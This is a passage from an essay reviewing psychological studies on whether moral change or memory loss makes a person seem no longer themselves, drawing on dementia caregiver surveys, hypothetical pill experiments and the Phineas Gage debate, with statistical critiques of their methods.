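Together, the seven predictors accounted for 65% of the variation in perceived identity change. Only moral change and language loss had statistically significant effects, and the effect of moral change was almost five times as large. The language result is less dependable, because language loss had no significant effect when FTD and Alzheimer's were modeled separately. It is still plausible, since people who can't find their words are much less able to show their families who they are.

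The model's fairest comparison is between moral traits and personality traits, because each group has 15 items, the two sets of ratings are about equally reliable, and the same relative gave both on the same scale. Moral change still strongly predicts identity change, and personality change adds no predictive power. The contrast is much sharper than in the pill study, where losing a personality trait counted nearly as much as losing a moral one.

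A coefficient near zero means that once we know how much a patient has changed morally, knowing how much his personality has changed doesn't improve the prediction. Relatives may still have cared when a funny man stopped joking. If patients who lose their compassion tend to lose their humour too, the model may attribute most of the shared effect to moral change.

### Does memory loss really have no effect?

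The Association for Psychological Science announced the study under the headline *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*. The abstract of *Neurodegeneration and Identity* makes a slightly more careful claim, that amnesia has "no measurable impact" on whether identity persists. That claim depends heavily on how well the study measured amnesia.

The combined model measures moral change with 15 ratings and amnesia with only one. A single rating is noisy, because a caregiver may tick "severe" after a bad night and "moderate" a week later. With 15 ratings, such errors largely cancel out, and the model can estimate and correct for what remains. It can't do this with a single rating, so it treats the amnesia rating as exact.

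An invented example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose moral change and memory loss matter equally, each with a true coefficient of 0.40, and have a correlation of 0.50 because both get worse as the disease advances. Each then has a correlation of 0.60 with identity change (0.40 directly, plus half of 0.40 through the other). Suppose also that we measure moral change perfectly, but the memory ratings have a reliability of 0.5, meaning that only half their variation reflects real differences in memory.

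Noise in a rating multiplies its correlations by the square root of its reliability, which here is about 0.71. The correlation between the memory rating and identity change falls from 0.60 to 0.42, and its correlation with moral change falls from 0.50 to 0.35. The model's estimate for memory is then (0.42 − 0.35 × 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.35²), or about 0.24. The same calculation for moral change gives about 0.51. Memory looks less than half as important as morality, even though we built the example with equal effects. The estimate for moral change is too high because moral change is correlated with the memory loss that the noisy rating missed.

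Noise in the memory ratings can't by itself reconcile the memory theory with the results, however. It would reduce a true effect of 0.40 to 0.24, not to the observed −0.03. The published *p* value implies a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.14 to 0.09 for the amnesia coefficient. Under the example's assumptions, a coefficient of 0.09 would correspond to a true effect of about 0.14, still far below the effect of moral change. If the memory ratings were even moderately reliable, the combined model is good evidence that memory loss matters less than moral change across the three diseases, but it doesn't show that memory loss has no effect.

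There is also some doubt about what the amnesia rating measured. Relatives of FTD and ALS patients rated an item called "amnesia", but the published symptom list for Alzheimer's instead has several narrower items, such as episodic memory loss and difficulty remembering new information. It is unclear which of them represented amnesia in the combined model. This is important because Alzheimer's patients were the largest group and the one in which memory loss matters most.

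The separate model of the 114 Alzheimer's patients measured memory better. It combined five ratings, covering episodic memory, semantic memory, personally meaningful information, general information, and information that the patient knew before the disease. With this better measure, the coefficient for memory loss rose to 0.281, more than half that for moral change. (The table of results gives 0.517 for moral change, while the text gives 0.56. The difference doesn't affect the argument.)

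The *p* value for memory loss was 0.097, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Strohminger and Nichols conclude that moral change was the only predictor. But the rough 95% interval for memory loss runs from −0.05 to 0.61, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a coefficient as high as the one for moral change. The sample of 114 patients was too small to distinguish these possibilities. Strohminger and Nichols cite 200 as the recommended minimum for this kind of analysis.

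When they entered the five memory ratings separately, none was significant. This adds little, because the five ratings measure nearly the same thing and any effect would be split among them. An effect of memory loss may also be hard to detect in a group where almost everyone has it. If most patients have lost a great deal of memory, their ratings will be similar and can't explain why some patients seem more changed than others.

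The separate model of the 76 FTD patients provides more evidence about character than about memory. In it, Strohminger and Nichols replaced the moral traits with four symptoms: antisocial behaviour, reduced empathy, reduced social inhibitions and apathy. The coefficient for this group of symptoms was 0.80, and no other symptom had a significant effect. Amnesia, again measured by a single rating, had a coefficient of −0.10. The result for moral change was much the same when they restored the 15 traits, so it doesn't depend on one way of measuring character.

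The result depends on what counts as moral. The survey defined apathy as indifference towards one's surroundings, which sounds more like a loss of interest than a loss of conscience. Strohminger and Nichols grouped apathy with the moral symptoms because its ratings rose and fell with those of the other three. Ratings of blunted emotions and agitation also followed this pattern, so closely that they left both symptoms out of the FTD model. The study therefore can't cleanly separate moral decline from emotional withdrawal in FTD. The Alzheimer's model did include blunted emotions, which had almost no effect.

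### One relative, one questionnaire

In one sitting, each relative described how the patient's traits and identity had changed. A wife who is exhausted and grieving may give harsh answers about both. Reported moral change would then predict reported identity change even if neither change had caused the other, because both reports would partly reflect her distress.

The result for personality traits counts against the simplest version of this worry. The same relatives rated those traits by the same method, so a general tendency to give gloomy answers should have affected them too. But a resentful wife could mark down only the traits the study counts as moral, because loyalty, gratitude and compassion describe how her husband treats her, while unconventionality and artistic interest mostly don't.

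The sample adds to this concern, because most respondents were women describing a husband or partner, and all were recruited through support groups, which may attract people whose relatives are especially difficult to care for. Adult children, friends or colleagues might care about other things. Respondents also had to compare the patient with the person he or she had been about eight years earlier, and they may have remembered that person as kinder than he or she was.

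The same difficulty affects the study's last result. Strohminger and Nichols asked how much each relationship had deteriorated, and moral change predicted deterioration with a coefficient of 0.59. They then added perceived identity change to the model as a possible intermediate step. The coefficient was 0.75 from moral change to identity change and 0.70 from identity change to deterioration. Multiplying these gives about 0.53, nearly all of the original 0.59. The remaining direct effect of moral change was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Strohminger and Nichols infer that relationships suffer because the patient no longer seems to be the same person.

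A wife might also come to see her husband as a stranger because the marriage has broken down. The researchers tested this by reversing the order, and found that deterioration predicted identity change less strongly (a coefficient of 0.42) than identity change predicted deterioration. They treat this as support for their original order, but the support is weak because the relatives answered everything at the same time, and comparing the sizes of two coefficients can't show which change came first. Showing that would require questioning the same families repeatedly as the disease progressed.

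An independent measure of the patient's character would also help. In a paper on how a patient's symptoms affect a spouse's sense that the marriage continues, Lewis and Riley (2021) describe an earlier study by Poveda and colleagues that came close to providing one. Patients' scores on a test of reading faces and tones of voice did not correlate with how far their spouses felt the relationship had continued. This doesn't contradict the findings about character, because the test measures social perception, and someone can read faces well and still be cruel. But the evidence linking moral change to identity change comes almost entirely from relatives' reports of both.

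### Other families

In a newer study of the same two dementias, *She starts to be her old self again*, Harris, Baird and Harris (2023) asked relatives to describe patients before and after the disease began. Relatives thought behavioural FTD disrupted identity more than Alzheimer's did, and they more often attributed negative moral traits to FTD patients. Their assessments of moral character were also related to how far they thought the patient's self had continued. This supports the main pattern in a different group of families, though it also relies on relatives' judgments.

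Lewis and Riley studied 35 people caring for a spouse or partner with dementia. Their questionnaire measured the continuity of the relationship, which includes whether the patient seems the same person as well as whether the carer still feels love and part of a couple. Carers felt less continuity when the patient was disruptive, had trouble communicating or needed more help with daily activities. Memory problems and depression did not correlate significantly with continuity. When Lewis and Riley analysed the three significant predictors together, only disruptive behaviour and the need for help independently predicted continuity.

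This apparent second finding that memory doesn't matter has the same weakness as the first. The memory scale had low reliability, and with 35 carers the study could reliably detect only large correlations. Lewis and Riley advise caution about the memory result.

Lewis and Riley's finding about daily help is harder to fit with the essential-moral-self hypothesis, because needing help to wash or dress is not a moral failing. They suggest that this need may indicate how much a person has changed overall, in which case the amount of change matters as well as the kind. Strohminger and Nichols showed only that daily functioning was similar across the three diseases, and did not include it as a predictor in their model.

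But a patient's dependence doesn't determine how much continuity their partner feels in any individual couple. One patient in the study scored 58 out of 60 for dependence, yet their partner felt about as much continuity as the typical carer. The carer who felt the least continuity was looking after someone less dependent than most.

Jeran, Blawert and colleagues (2026), in *Views on dementia among informal caregivers of people with dementia*, reviewed 42 interview and focus-group studies from 22 countries, with a total of 873 caregivers. In 23 of these studies, caregivers talked about changes in personality, and some said the patient had become a different person altogether. They described patients as rude, selfish, manipulative, aggressive, or absent and without emotion.

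These accounts also include memory loss. Caregivers mostly defined dementia by its cognitive symptoms, such as forgetfulness and confusion. They also feared the day when the patient would no longer recognise them, and grieved when it came. The inability to recognise loved ones scored highly in the pill study, but the 2015 survey has no item for it. Its nearest item, on memory for "personally meaningful information", could cover a wife's face or the name of a childhood dog. Jeran and colleagues count how many studies raised each theme, so their review can't show whether changes in character or memory mattered more to families.

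Relatives of FTD patients talk about conduct and emotional distance. In *The Impact of Caring on Psychological Wellbeing*, carers describe behaviour that was "the exact opposite" of what it had been. *Caregiver Experience with Frontotemporal Degeneration (FTD)* (Kane, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,246 past and current caregivers named changes in language, personality, mood and behaviour as the most distressing.

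The changes aren't always clearly for the worse morally. Bruinsma, Peetoom and colleagues (2022), in *Behind closed doors*, interviewed a Dutch family whose father had behavioural FTD. He had been authoritarian, ran the family business, and expected his wife and children to live up to his standards. As the disease developed, he began to agree with his wife more often. She found this deeply unsatisfying because she thought he had lost interest in her, and she considered divorce. Later, the eldest son described him as "part of the furniture". The father might have scored as more obedient and less domineering on a list of traits, but his family missed having him respond to them.

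The diagnosis also changed how the family judged him. His first symptoms had probably appeared about eight years earlier, and his wife now realised that the decline of the marriage was not his fault. Bruinsma and colleagues note that families often mistake early FTD for stress, marital trouble or a midlife crisis. FTD usually begins before the age of 65, when few families expect dementia, so relatives may spend years blaming the person for symptoms of the disease. This could explain some of the gap between FTD and Alzheimer's, because relatives are less likely to take an old man's forgetfulness as a sign of how he feels about them.

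### How patients see themselves

Patients often say they have not become someone else. Clare, Martyr and colleagues (2020), in *Discontinuity in the Subjective Experience of Self Among People with Mild-To-Moderate Dementia*, asked 1,465 British patients whether they were still the same person they had always been; 72% agreed, 6% were neutral and 21% disagreed.

The patients who said they felt like a different person had almost the same average score on a cognitive test as the other patients, 69.5 against 69.7. They differed mainly in being more depressed and lonelier, with lower self-esteem and less satisfaction with their lives. We can't tell whether feeling like a different person made them unhappy or the reverse. The test measures general cognition, so it could have missed an effect specific to episodic memory, and the study excluded people with severe dementia. Still, if memory loss normally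 made people feel like someone else, we would expect the patients who felt that way to have scored lower.

In *The Persistence of the Self over Time in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Tippett, Prebble and Addis (2018) asked patients with Alzheimer's, patients with milder memory impairment and healthy older people whether they were the same person as in their early twenties. Half of each patient group said yes (7 of 14 in both), as did 11 of the 25 healthy people (44%). The groups are too small to rule out a real difference, but nothing in the figures suggests that losing episodic memory makes people doubt that they are the same person. More than half of the healthy group did not give a clear yes, so people can deny being the same person without having any disease.

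The Alzheimer's patients differed in how they explained their answers. One patient with quite advanced memory loss was sure of being the same person but could give no reason beyond feeling the same. Patients who were more certain of their continuity tended to give simpler explanations. Tippett and colleagues had proposed that people can keep a sense of continuity without episodic memory if they still know the general story of their lives. Even a rather disordered life story seemed to be enough for patients to believe firmly that they were the same person, though not enough for them to explain that belief in a sophisticated way.

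Rathbone, Ellis and colleagues, in *Using memories to support the self in Alzheimer's disease*, also found the self largely intact in patients with severe loss of episodic memory, and they attribute much of this to semantic memory. This matters for any comparison of memory with character, because memory loss that spares the facts of a person's own life is much less severe than Jim's total amnesia.

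When people with early dementia describe who they are, morality is less prominent than it is in relatives' ratings. Regier and Cotter (2023), in *Self-Reported Components of Self-Identity in Persons Living with Early-Stage Dementia*, held focus groups with 20 patients and found six themes: work, family role, personal characteristics, hobbies, religion and social networks. Honesty or kindness might come under personal characteristics, but neither is a separate theme. However, the patients described what makes up their identity, not which loss would end it, and people may take their own decency for granted.

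Results from patients with FTD are the hardest to interpret. El Haj and colleagues asked their 13 patients to complete as many sentences beginning "I am" as they could in one minute. The patients averaged 5.8 sentences and healthy people averaged 8.7, which could mean that the patients' sense of self had weakened. But patients who completed fewer sentences also produced fewer words beginning with P in another one-minute test, so the "I am" task may partly have measured how easily they found words.

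In the British survey, 12 of the 52 patients with FTD (23%) denied being the same person, compared with 166 of the 813 with Alzheimer's (20%). The gap that relatives see between the two diseases almost disappears when patients judge themselves. The comparison is imprecise with only 52 FTD patients, but lack of insight could explain the similar rates. In Kane and colleagues' survey, only 36% of caregivers said that the patient was aware or mostly aware of the symptoms. Of the 103 patients in the British survey who acknowledged no difficulties from their dementia, 97 did not report feeling like a different person. *Authenticity and brain health* suggests that people with behavioural FTD may have trouble updating what they know about themselves. A man who has turned cold towards his wife may therefore still describe himself as affectionate and sincerely report that he hasn't changed.

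## Why moral change counts for so much

When relatives of people with dementia report moral change, they usually describe a decline, such as a considerate husband becoming rude or cold. They could be reacting to the amount of change or to the change being for the worse. We can't tell which from their answers, because few of them have seen a cruel relative become kind.

Psychologists have proposed four main explanations for the weight people give to moral change. People may believe that everyone is good deep down, so that someone who turns bad has lost their real self. They may care most about whatever holds relationships together. They may think moral traits are among the features that shape the rest of a mind. Or they may be reacting to changes they neither expected nor wanted. All four could be partly true, but they have different implications for when losing a memory should matter.

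### A good self underneath

Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, gave 140 people one of two versions of the Gage story. In one, Phineas is extremely kind and enjoys helping people until an iron spike goes through his head, and afterwards he is extremely cruel and enjoys harming them. In the other, he starts out cruel and ends up kind. Both versions use the same traits in opposite orders, so the amount of change is the same.

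Participants then read about two people who disagree. Art thinks that Phineas has changed but is still the same person. Bart thinks that Phineas no longer exists and that the man after the accident is someone else. Participants marked their own view from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart). The average was 3.26 when Phineas turned cruel and 2.61 when he turned kind.

So direction matters, but the effect is modest, at 0.36 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the cruel ending would be closer to Bart than a randomly chosen reader of the kind ending about 60% of the time. Both averages are also below the midpoint of 4, so people leaned towards Art even when Phineas turned cruel. (In Knobe, in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, the proposed reason is that people think the cruel man is Phineas in one sense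 and not in another.)

The usual explanation for the direction effect is that people believe the true self is good. On this view, a cruel man who turns kind is becoming who he really was, and the opposite change takes a man away from his true self. Newman, Bloom and Knobe found evidence for this belief in 2014. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of their experiments with 803 Americans, after reviewers had approved the plan.

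Each participant read 12 short stories about people who had changed. Four had changed for the better, four for the worse, and four in a morally neutral way, such as in their taste in computers. They rated on a nine-point scale how true each person now was to the deepest part of their being. The average rating was 6.81 after a good change, 5.74 after a neutral one and 5.23 after a bad one.

What counts as good depends on who is judging. Liberals gave an average of 6.11 to changes in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian, and 4.89 to changes in a conservative direction, such as from unpatriotic to patriotic. Conservatives gave them 5.57 and 6.63, respectively. People seem to expect anyone's true self to share their own values.

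Other answers in the same study fit the theory less well. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each change reflected the person's true self. Good changes averaged 68.4, bad changes 54.9 and neutral changes, such as switching computers, 45.7, so participants seemed to think bad changes reflected the true self more than neutral ones did. In one story about a boss, 59% of participants attributed the change for the worse to the boss's true self, and only 44% attributed the change for the better to it.

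The pill study is a bigger problem for this explanation. If people think everyone is good underneath, they should think a pill that removes psychopathy leaves a person more himself. Yet participants rated that pill as changing a person more than any other moral pill, and on average they rated removing faults as a slightly bigger change than removing virtues. The faults may have been more extreme than the virtues, and the study asked how different the person would be, which is not the question Art and Bart were arguing about. Even so, belief in a good true self explains at most why decline counts for more than improvement. It doesn't explain why people think a large moral improvement changes a person more than losing cherished memories does.

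### What friends would notice

A second possibility is that people judge a change by what it would do to relationships. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) tested this in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, using hypothetical pills that alter beliefs and memories. They separated widely shared moral beliefs, such as beliefs about whether murder is wrong, from controversial ones, such as beliefs about whether abortion is wrong. In their first study, 103 adults rated how much each pill would change them and a stranger called Chris, from 0% (the same person) to 100% (completely different).

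| What the pill alters | Change to oneself | Change to Chris |
|---|---|---|
| Widely shared moral beliefs | 41.5% | 43.4% |
| Memories | 35.5% | 35.9% |
| Controversial moral beliefs | 35.1% | 35.9% |
| Preferences | 27.9% | 27.3% |

Widely shared moral beliefs scored significantly higher than controversial ones, which scored about the same as memories. Controversial beliefs, such as those about abortion, are still moral beliefs, so these results count against the idea that anything moral is central to identity. The difference between widely shared moral beliefs and memories was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, but it was significant in their second study, with 266 adults (49.3% against 40.1%).

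The memory pills were also milder, because they made people remember an event differently, whereas the earlier pills removed memories altogether. A changed belief about stealing may likewise seem less drastic than becoming a criminal. The gap between morality and memory could therefore have shrunk because of the moral items, the memory items or both.

Heiphetz and colleagues suggest that a belief about murder matters more than one about abortion because shared moral beliefs hold communities together. Someone who decided that murder was acceptable would lose most of their friends, but people on either side of the abortion debate can find many others who agree with them. In a third study, 115 adults first rated how much a change in each belief would alter their relationships and how important the belief was to them. They then rated how much they themselves would change.

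In the statistical model, the gap between shared and controversial beliefs was 17 points. Holding the expected effect on relationships constant reduced the gap to about 8 points, which was no longer significant (*p* = 0.07). Holding importance constant reduced it to about 10 points, which was still just significant (*p* = 0.04). The researchers concluded that relationships explained the gap and importance did not, but 8 and 10 points are too close to support a sharp distinction. Asking about relationships first may also have led people to think about them when they rated identity.

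A separate difficulty for the importance explanation is that people in the first study rated their memories as no more important to them than their preferences, yet thought that altering a memory would change them more. Effects on relationships might explain this. In the second study, people who expected altered memories to affect their relationships more also expected to change more themselves. But that link may arise only because some people give high ratings to everything, and the third study, which tested the relationship explanation most directly, didn't include memories.

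It is also unclear whether the damaged relationship or the perceived change in identity comes first. Strohminger and Nichols concluded from the caregiver study that relationships suffer because the patient no longer seems the same, while Heiphetz and colleagues propose the reverse. In a later study, *Who am I? The role of moral beliefs in children's and adults' understanding of identity*, Heiphetz, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) told 170 adults about people who had stopped or started believing that acts such as stealing were wrong. Participants judged that losing such a belief changed a person slightly more than gaining one (3.57 against 3.42 on a five-point scale).

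Expected changes in friendship could account for a little over a quarter of that difference. But when the researchers reversed the analysis, perceived identity change accounted for about the same share of the difference in expected friendship changes. Perhaps people believe that losing friends and changing as a person can each cause the other.

The children in the 2018 study are a useful test because young children think about friendship differently from adults. Strohminger's summary covers only beliefs and preferences, but the 62 children in the first experiment also judged changes to memories. They rated changes in widely shared moral beliefs above changes in controversial beliefs and preferences, as adults do, but unlike adults they did not rate the moral changes significantly above changes in memories.

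In the second experiment, children's ratings of how much friendships would change did not predict their ratings of how much the person would change. Only 27 children took part, because the researchers ran out of time at the museum where they were recruiting. If a larger study found the same result, relationships would be unlikely to be the reason children treat shared moral beliefs as central.

### What the rest of the mind hangs on

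Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2016), in *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept Determine Which Changes Disrupt Personal Identity*, doubt that any one kind of feature always matters most. They propose that a feature defines a person more if it has more causal connections to that person's other features. A memory of a lonely childhood, for example, might explain why a man is shy, prefers to spend time alone and is awkward in company. If he lost that memory, he would lose something connected to much of who he is.

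In their first experiment, 239 people considered 16 features, including honesty, shyness, childhood memories and height. They marked which features caused which others, either in themselves, in someone close to them or in people generally, and rated how much a change in each would disrupt identity. Features with more causal connections generally got higher ratings. For people judging themselves, the correlation between a feature's average number of connections and its average rating was 0.60.

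Fillers on the list, such as height and current hunger, inflate that figure because nobody would expect them to matter much. Within each person's own answers, the average correlation was 0.34. Among the 12 features the researchers had chosen as important, it fell to 0.15. Causal connections therefore help to separate important features from trivial ones, but they explain much less about why one important feature ranks above another.

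The best evidence comes from an experiment that swapped cause and effect in a story about a man called Jack. In one version, his memories of being lonely as a child cause his shyness, solitary tastes and awkwardness. In another, his shyness causes the memories, solitary tastes and awkwardness. Participants then judged whether someone who lacked the cause or someone who lacked one of its effects was more likely to be Jack.

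Across six such stories, 70% of the 56 participants' choices went to the person who still had the cause. Since the same memory or trait could be the cause in one version and an effect in another, its causal role must have made the difference. So a memory can be more central than a personality trait if people believe the trait grew out of it.

A feature can be central without causing any others. In other versions, three of Jack's features together produced the fourth, and 61% of the time participants chose the person who had kept the fourth. That feature had three connections, while each of its causes had only one. So people seem to count a feature's causes as well as its effects.

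One weakness is the wording of the question, since asking which person is *more likely* to be Jack sounds like asking for help in recognising him. Reid's distinction between evidence of identity and identity itself applies here too. Also, the explanation can account for the importance of morality only if people think moral traits have more connections than memories do. But some people, like one participant in the transplant study, evidently think character depends on memory.

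### Changes people see coming

In the first study of *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, Molouki and Bartels (2017) asked 292 people to imagine changes in 40 of their own characteristics. Each person imagined that the characteristics would all change in an unspecified direction, all improve or all worsen. They rated the changes from 0 ("I will really be myself") to 100 ("I will not at all be myself"). When the direction was unspecified, ratings averaged 63.1 for moral characteristics, 48.4 for personality, 37.1 for preferences, 31.1 for experiences and 26.2 for memories.

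The direction of change mattered here as well, with improvement averaging 27.0 over the whole list and worsening 50.4. This gap was much larger for morality and personality than for memories, and improvement had a fairly small effect in every category. Morality's large lead over memory therefore comes mostly from cases where people imagine getting worse or are not told which way they will change.

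In a second study, 299 people listed the characteristics they most expected to improve, to stay the same and to worsen. They then imagined one from each list improving, staying the same and worsening. The average was about 72 when a characteristic they had expected to stay the same got worse, and about 39 when one they had expected to get worse did so.

Of the memory items that people put on any list, 76% went on the list of things they expected to worsen, while 59% of the moral items went on the list of things they expected to stay the same. Memory loss may seem less disruptive partly because people expect it.

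What people want for themselves also affects their judgments of identity. In a third study, 310 people picked characteristics that they hoped to improve. On average, they rated the change to their identity at 14.7 if the characteristic improved and 32.8 if it stayed the same. Staying the same would have kept them most similar to their present selves, so they were not simply rating similarity. They seem to have included their plans for themselves in their idea of who they are.

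However, Strohminger and Nichols found nearly the opposite when they asked about changes in an old friend. The rarer people thought a change was, the less they thought it altered his true self. The two results may be compatible, because what people expect for themselves can differ from what they think is common. Someone may know that many people become more selfish with age and still not expect it to happen to him. But the conflict makes it risky to explain the whole gap between morality and memory by expectation.

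The wording of the scale is another concern, because people also say "I will not at all be myself" when they feel tired or let down. Molouki and Bartels chose this phrase over "fundamentally a different person" because it agreed best with their other measures, but it may reflect disappointment as well as a loss of continuity.

### A forgotten promise

Suppose Anna and Ruth have been friends for 30 years, and Anna once promised to raise Ruth's son if Ruth died. Anna then loses her memory of the promise and of the years in which they became close. She is as honest and loyal as ever, and would keep any promise she knew she had made. How much of Anna is gone?

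If people care about a good true self, very little has been lost. Anna has not become a worse person, and if she fails the boy, it will be through ignorance. If they care about relationships, the loss depends on what Ruth finds. She might remind Anna of the promise, hear her say "of course", and find the friendship much as it was. Or she might find that Anna now treats her politely, like an acquaintance, in which case a great deal has been lost.

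If people count causal connections, the effect of losing the memory depends on how much it explains about Anna. Perhaps she turned down a job abroad and bought a bigger house because of the promise. Losing the memory would then remove the reason for much of how she lives, even if Ruth never found out. If people mostly go by whether a change is expected, Anna's age matters, because forgetting an old promise is less surprising at 85 than at 35.

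The explanations also make different predictions if Anna instead forgets a betrayal, and she and Ruth become friends again. Heiphetz and colleagues asked only how much relationships would change, so on their account a mended friendship could disrupt identity as much as a broken one. But people who see improvement as a return to the true self should think that Anna has lost hardly anything. An experiment could test these explanations by varying Anna's age, Ruth's reaction and the effects of the promise one at a time.

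None of the experiments described here includes such a case. The pill study comes closest, because failing to recognise loved ones changed a person far more than failing to recognise celebrities. That supports the relationship explanation, but it also fits the causal explanation, because the people we love are usually connected to more of our habits, plans and feelings than celebrities are.

Tobia tested the reverse case, in which the memory of a promise survives and the character behind it changes. In the story, which comes from Parfit, a young Russian with socialist ideals expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He signs a document giving it away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks for that consent. Years later, he asks for it. In Tobia's reversed version, the young man wants to keep the land from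 the peasants and the old man wants them to have it.

On the scale from Art to Bart, the average was 3.63 when the Russian abandoned his generous plan and 2.85 when he became generous. But in this experiment Art also said the old man could release his wife from her promise, and Bart said he could not. A participant who wanted the peasants to have the land would therefore side with Bart in the original version and with Art in the reversed one, and that preference alone could produce the result, whatever participants thought about identity.

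An experiment in Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* has the same problem. A brain operation changes a man's character, and he then asks researchers to destroy the data they collected about him before the operation. People were more inclined to accept that he was the same person, with the right to make this request, when he had turned from cruel to kind (2.77) than when he had turned from kind to cruel (3.80). But they may just have been more willing to grant a kind man's request.

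### Judging oneself and judging others

Strohminger and Nichols suggested that people would miss their own memories more than their friends would. Later experiments give this little support. In the first study by Heiphetz and colleagues, the ratings for oneself and for Chris never differed by more than about two points. Molouki and Bartels asked people only about themselves, and morality's lead over memory was larger than in the original pill study. Chen and colleagues found that causal connections predicted people's ratings about equally well whether they were judging themselves or others.

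People judge themselves somewhat differently from others. Lee and Feldman's participants rated their own true self 82.8 out of 100 for moral goodness and the average person's 71.8. In the second study by Heiphetz and colleagues, people thought a pill would change Chris more than a pill would change them, but the difference was clear only when they had read that the pill altered what Chris cared about most. They had read nothing like that about themselves, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

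In *Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation*, Urminsky and Bartels are more cautious about self-judgments. They point out that the most disruptive change may be in moral values for one person and in life goals or memories for another. This is compatible with the results of Molouki and Bartels, since many people can differ from a clear average.

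All these self-judgments also come from people who have not changed. An honest woman who imagines becoming dishonest condemns the change by her present standards, but if she actually changed, she might be comfortable with it. In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, Jennifer Rowe asks a related question, whether people would be more willing to accept the new Gage as the old one if he knew about his change and embraced it. Tobia's versions of the Gage story leave out what Gage thinks of the change.

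### How large is the gap?

Three of the pill and self-change studies used scales from 0 to 100, which makes it easy to see how much the gap between morality and memory varies.

| Study | Moral items | Moral average | Memory average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molouki and Bartels, changes in oneself | Moral characteristics | 63.1 | 26.2 |
| Strohminger and Nichols, pills that remove traits | Moral traits | 60.7 | 39.2 |
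| Heiphetz and colleagues, pills taken by oneself | Widely shared moral beliefs | 41.5 | 35.5 |
| Heiphetz and colleagues, pills taken by oneself | Controversial moral beliefs | 35.1 | 35.5 |

The gap ranges from 37 points to nothing. The exact sizes aren't comparable because the scales had different labels. But the last two rows come from the same people using the same scale, and differ only in the choice of moral beliefs. The scores for traumatic memories and for commuting in the original pill study show that the choice of memories matters at least as much.

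The claim that morality matters more than memory is therefore about averages over lists that psychologists drew up, often without saying whether the person was getting better or worse. Those averages are a poor guide to any single comparison. For example, a promise that someone has organised her life around could easily matter more to who she is than her opinion on abortion.

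## Whether "same person" means one individual or a similar one

The averages for morality and memory come from questions about whether someone is "still Jim" or "the same person". If most participants who say no mean only that Jim has changed a lot, the experiments measure what makes people seem different and are weak evidence about what people think it takes to go on existing.

### Words for "the same"

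When Lithuanian speakers contrast *tas pats* with *toks pats*, the first means numerically the same and the second means the same in qualities. In 2016, Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika used these phrases to test a claim by Nichols and Bruno, whose participants had mostly said that a future person couldn't be them without any of their memories. *The moral self and moral duties* reports that when the question made the two senses explicit, Lithuanians were significantly more likely to agree that someone who had lost his memories was the same person. Berniūnas and Dranseika concluded that keeping one's memories may not be so critical to remaining the same individual.

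In *Nothing Personal* (2018), Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom make a similar criticism of the research on morality, arguing that many of the experiments fail to separate identity from similarity. In their view, if Jim loses his conscience in an accident, he still owes his old debts and can travel on his old passport. They think participants who call him a different person are describing how much he has changed.

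Psychologists often ask about a name instead, as in "still Jim", but names are ambiguous too. In *Proper names, rigidity, and empirical studies on judgments of identity across transformations*, Dranseika, Dagys and Berniūnas examine the usual justification for this method, which comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's view that a name is a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same individual in every possible situation. If participants use "Jim" that way, anyone who denies that the patient is Jim is denying that he is the man who had the accident.

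But people also use names to stand for qualities. Someone who complains that Vegas isn't Vegas any more doesn't think the city has vanished. Names can mislead in the other direction too. A family may say that Uncle Ralph is in the urn on the mantelpiece without believing there is a person in it. A participant's use of "Jim" is informative only if she is using the name rigidly. To tell whether she is, we would already need to know whether she thinks Jim and the patient are one individual, which is what the question was meant to find out.

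Dranseika and colleagues also point out that in three of the five original studies by Strohminger and Nichols (those about the soul, reincarnation and the old friend), the story presupposes that someone has persisted. Participants judge only which traits came with him or how deeply he has changed, so these studies can't show when people think someone has ceased to exist. The other two studies, about the transplant and the pills, leave open whether the person persists.

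### "If you become evil, do you die?"

Starmans and Bloom used the example of Bob, a kind young man who turns into a psychopath, robs stores and kicks dogs. *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, by De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues, reverses the story so that Bob starts as the psychopath and becomes kind. Bob changes by the same amount in both versions, so people judging only similarity should give the same answer to both. But people consistently say that the improved Bob is still the same person, and they are less willing to say so when he gets worse. De Freitas and colleagues report that, in their statistical analyses, beliefs about a morally good essence explained this difference and participants' ratings of similarity did not.

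They also take relatives at their word. They interpret the remark that Phineas Gage was "no longer Gage" to mean that the man people loved had gone, not just that he had become unpleasant. They think passports and taxes are irrelevant because these follow *legal* identity, which stays with a body with a birthdate and a continuous path through space. They conclude that people think moral goodness defines a person: "Eliminate this quality, and you eliminate the person."

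In their rejoinder, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accept the difference between the two Bobs and the explanation for it. But they argue that kindness can be the most important thing about Bob without his existence depending on it. They ask readers to think of anyone, real or fictional, who started out good and became immoral, and to consider whether that person disappeared and left the body to somebody else. They compare "no longer Gage" with "I'm just not myself today", which nobody means literally.

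They also don't accept that legal identity has so little to do with personal identity. Suppose Bob dies, and surgeons put Fred's brain into Bob's body. They argue that we would give the man who wakes up a different name and legal identity from Bob's because we wouldn't think he was Bob. By contrast, nobody proposes a new legal identity for a man who turns cruel.

A difference between improvement and decline shows that people care which way Bob changes, but the rejoinder is right that they could care about this and still believe that one Bob exists throughout. De Freitas and colleagues also have a point, because if ratings of similarity don't explain the difference, then "similarity" is at best an incomplete name for what participants are judging.

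### Counting the people in the story

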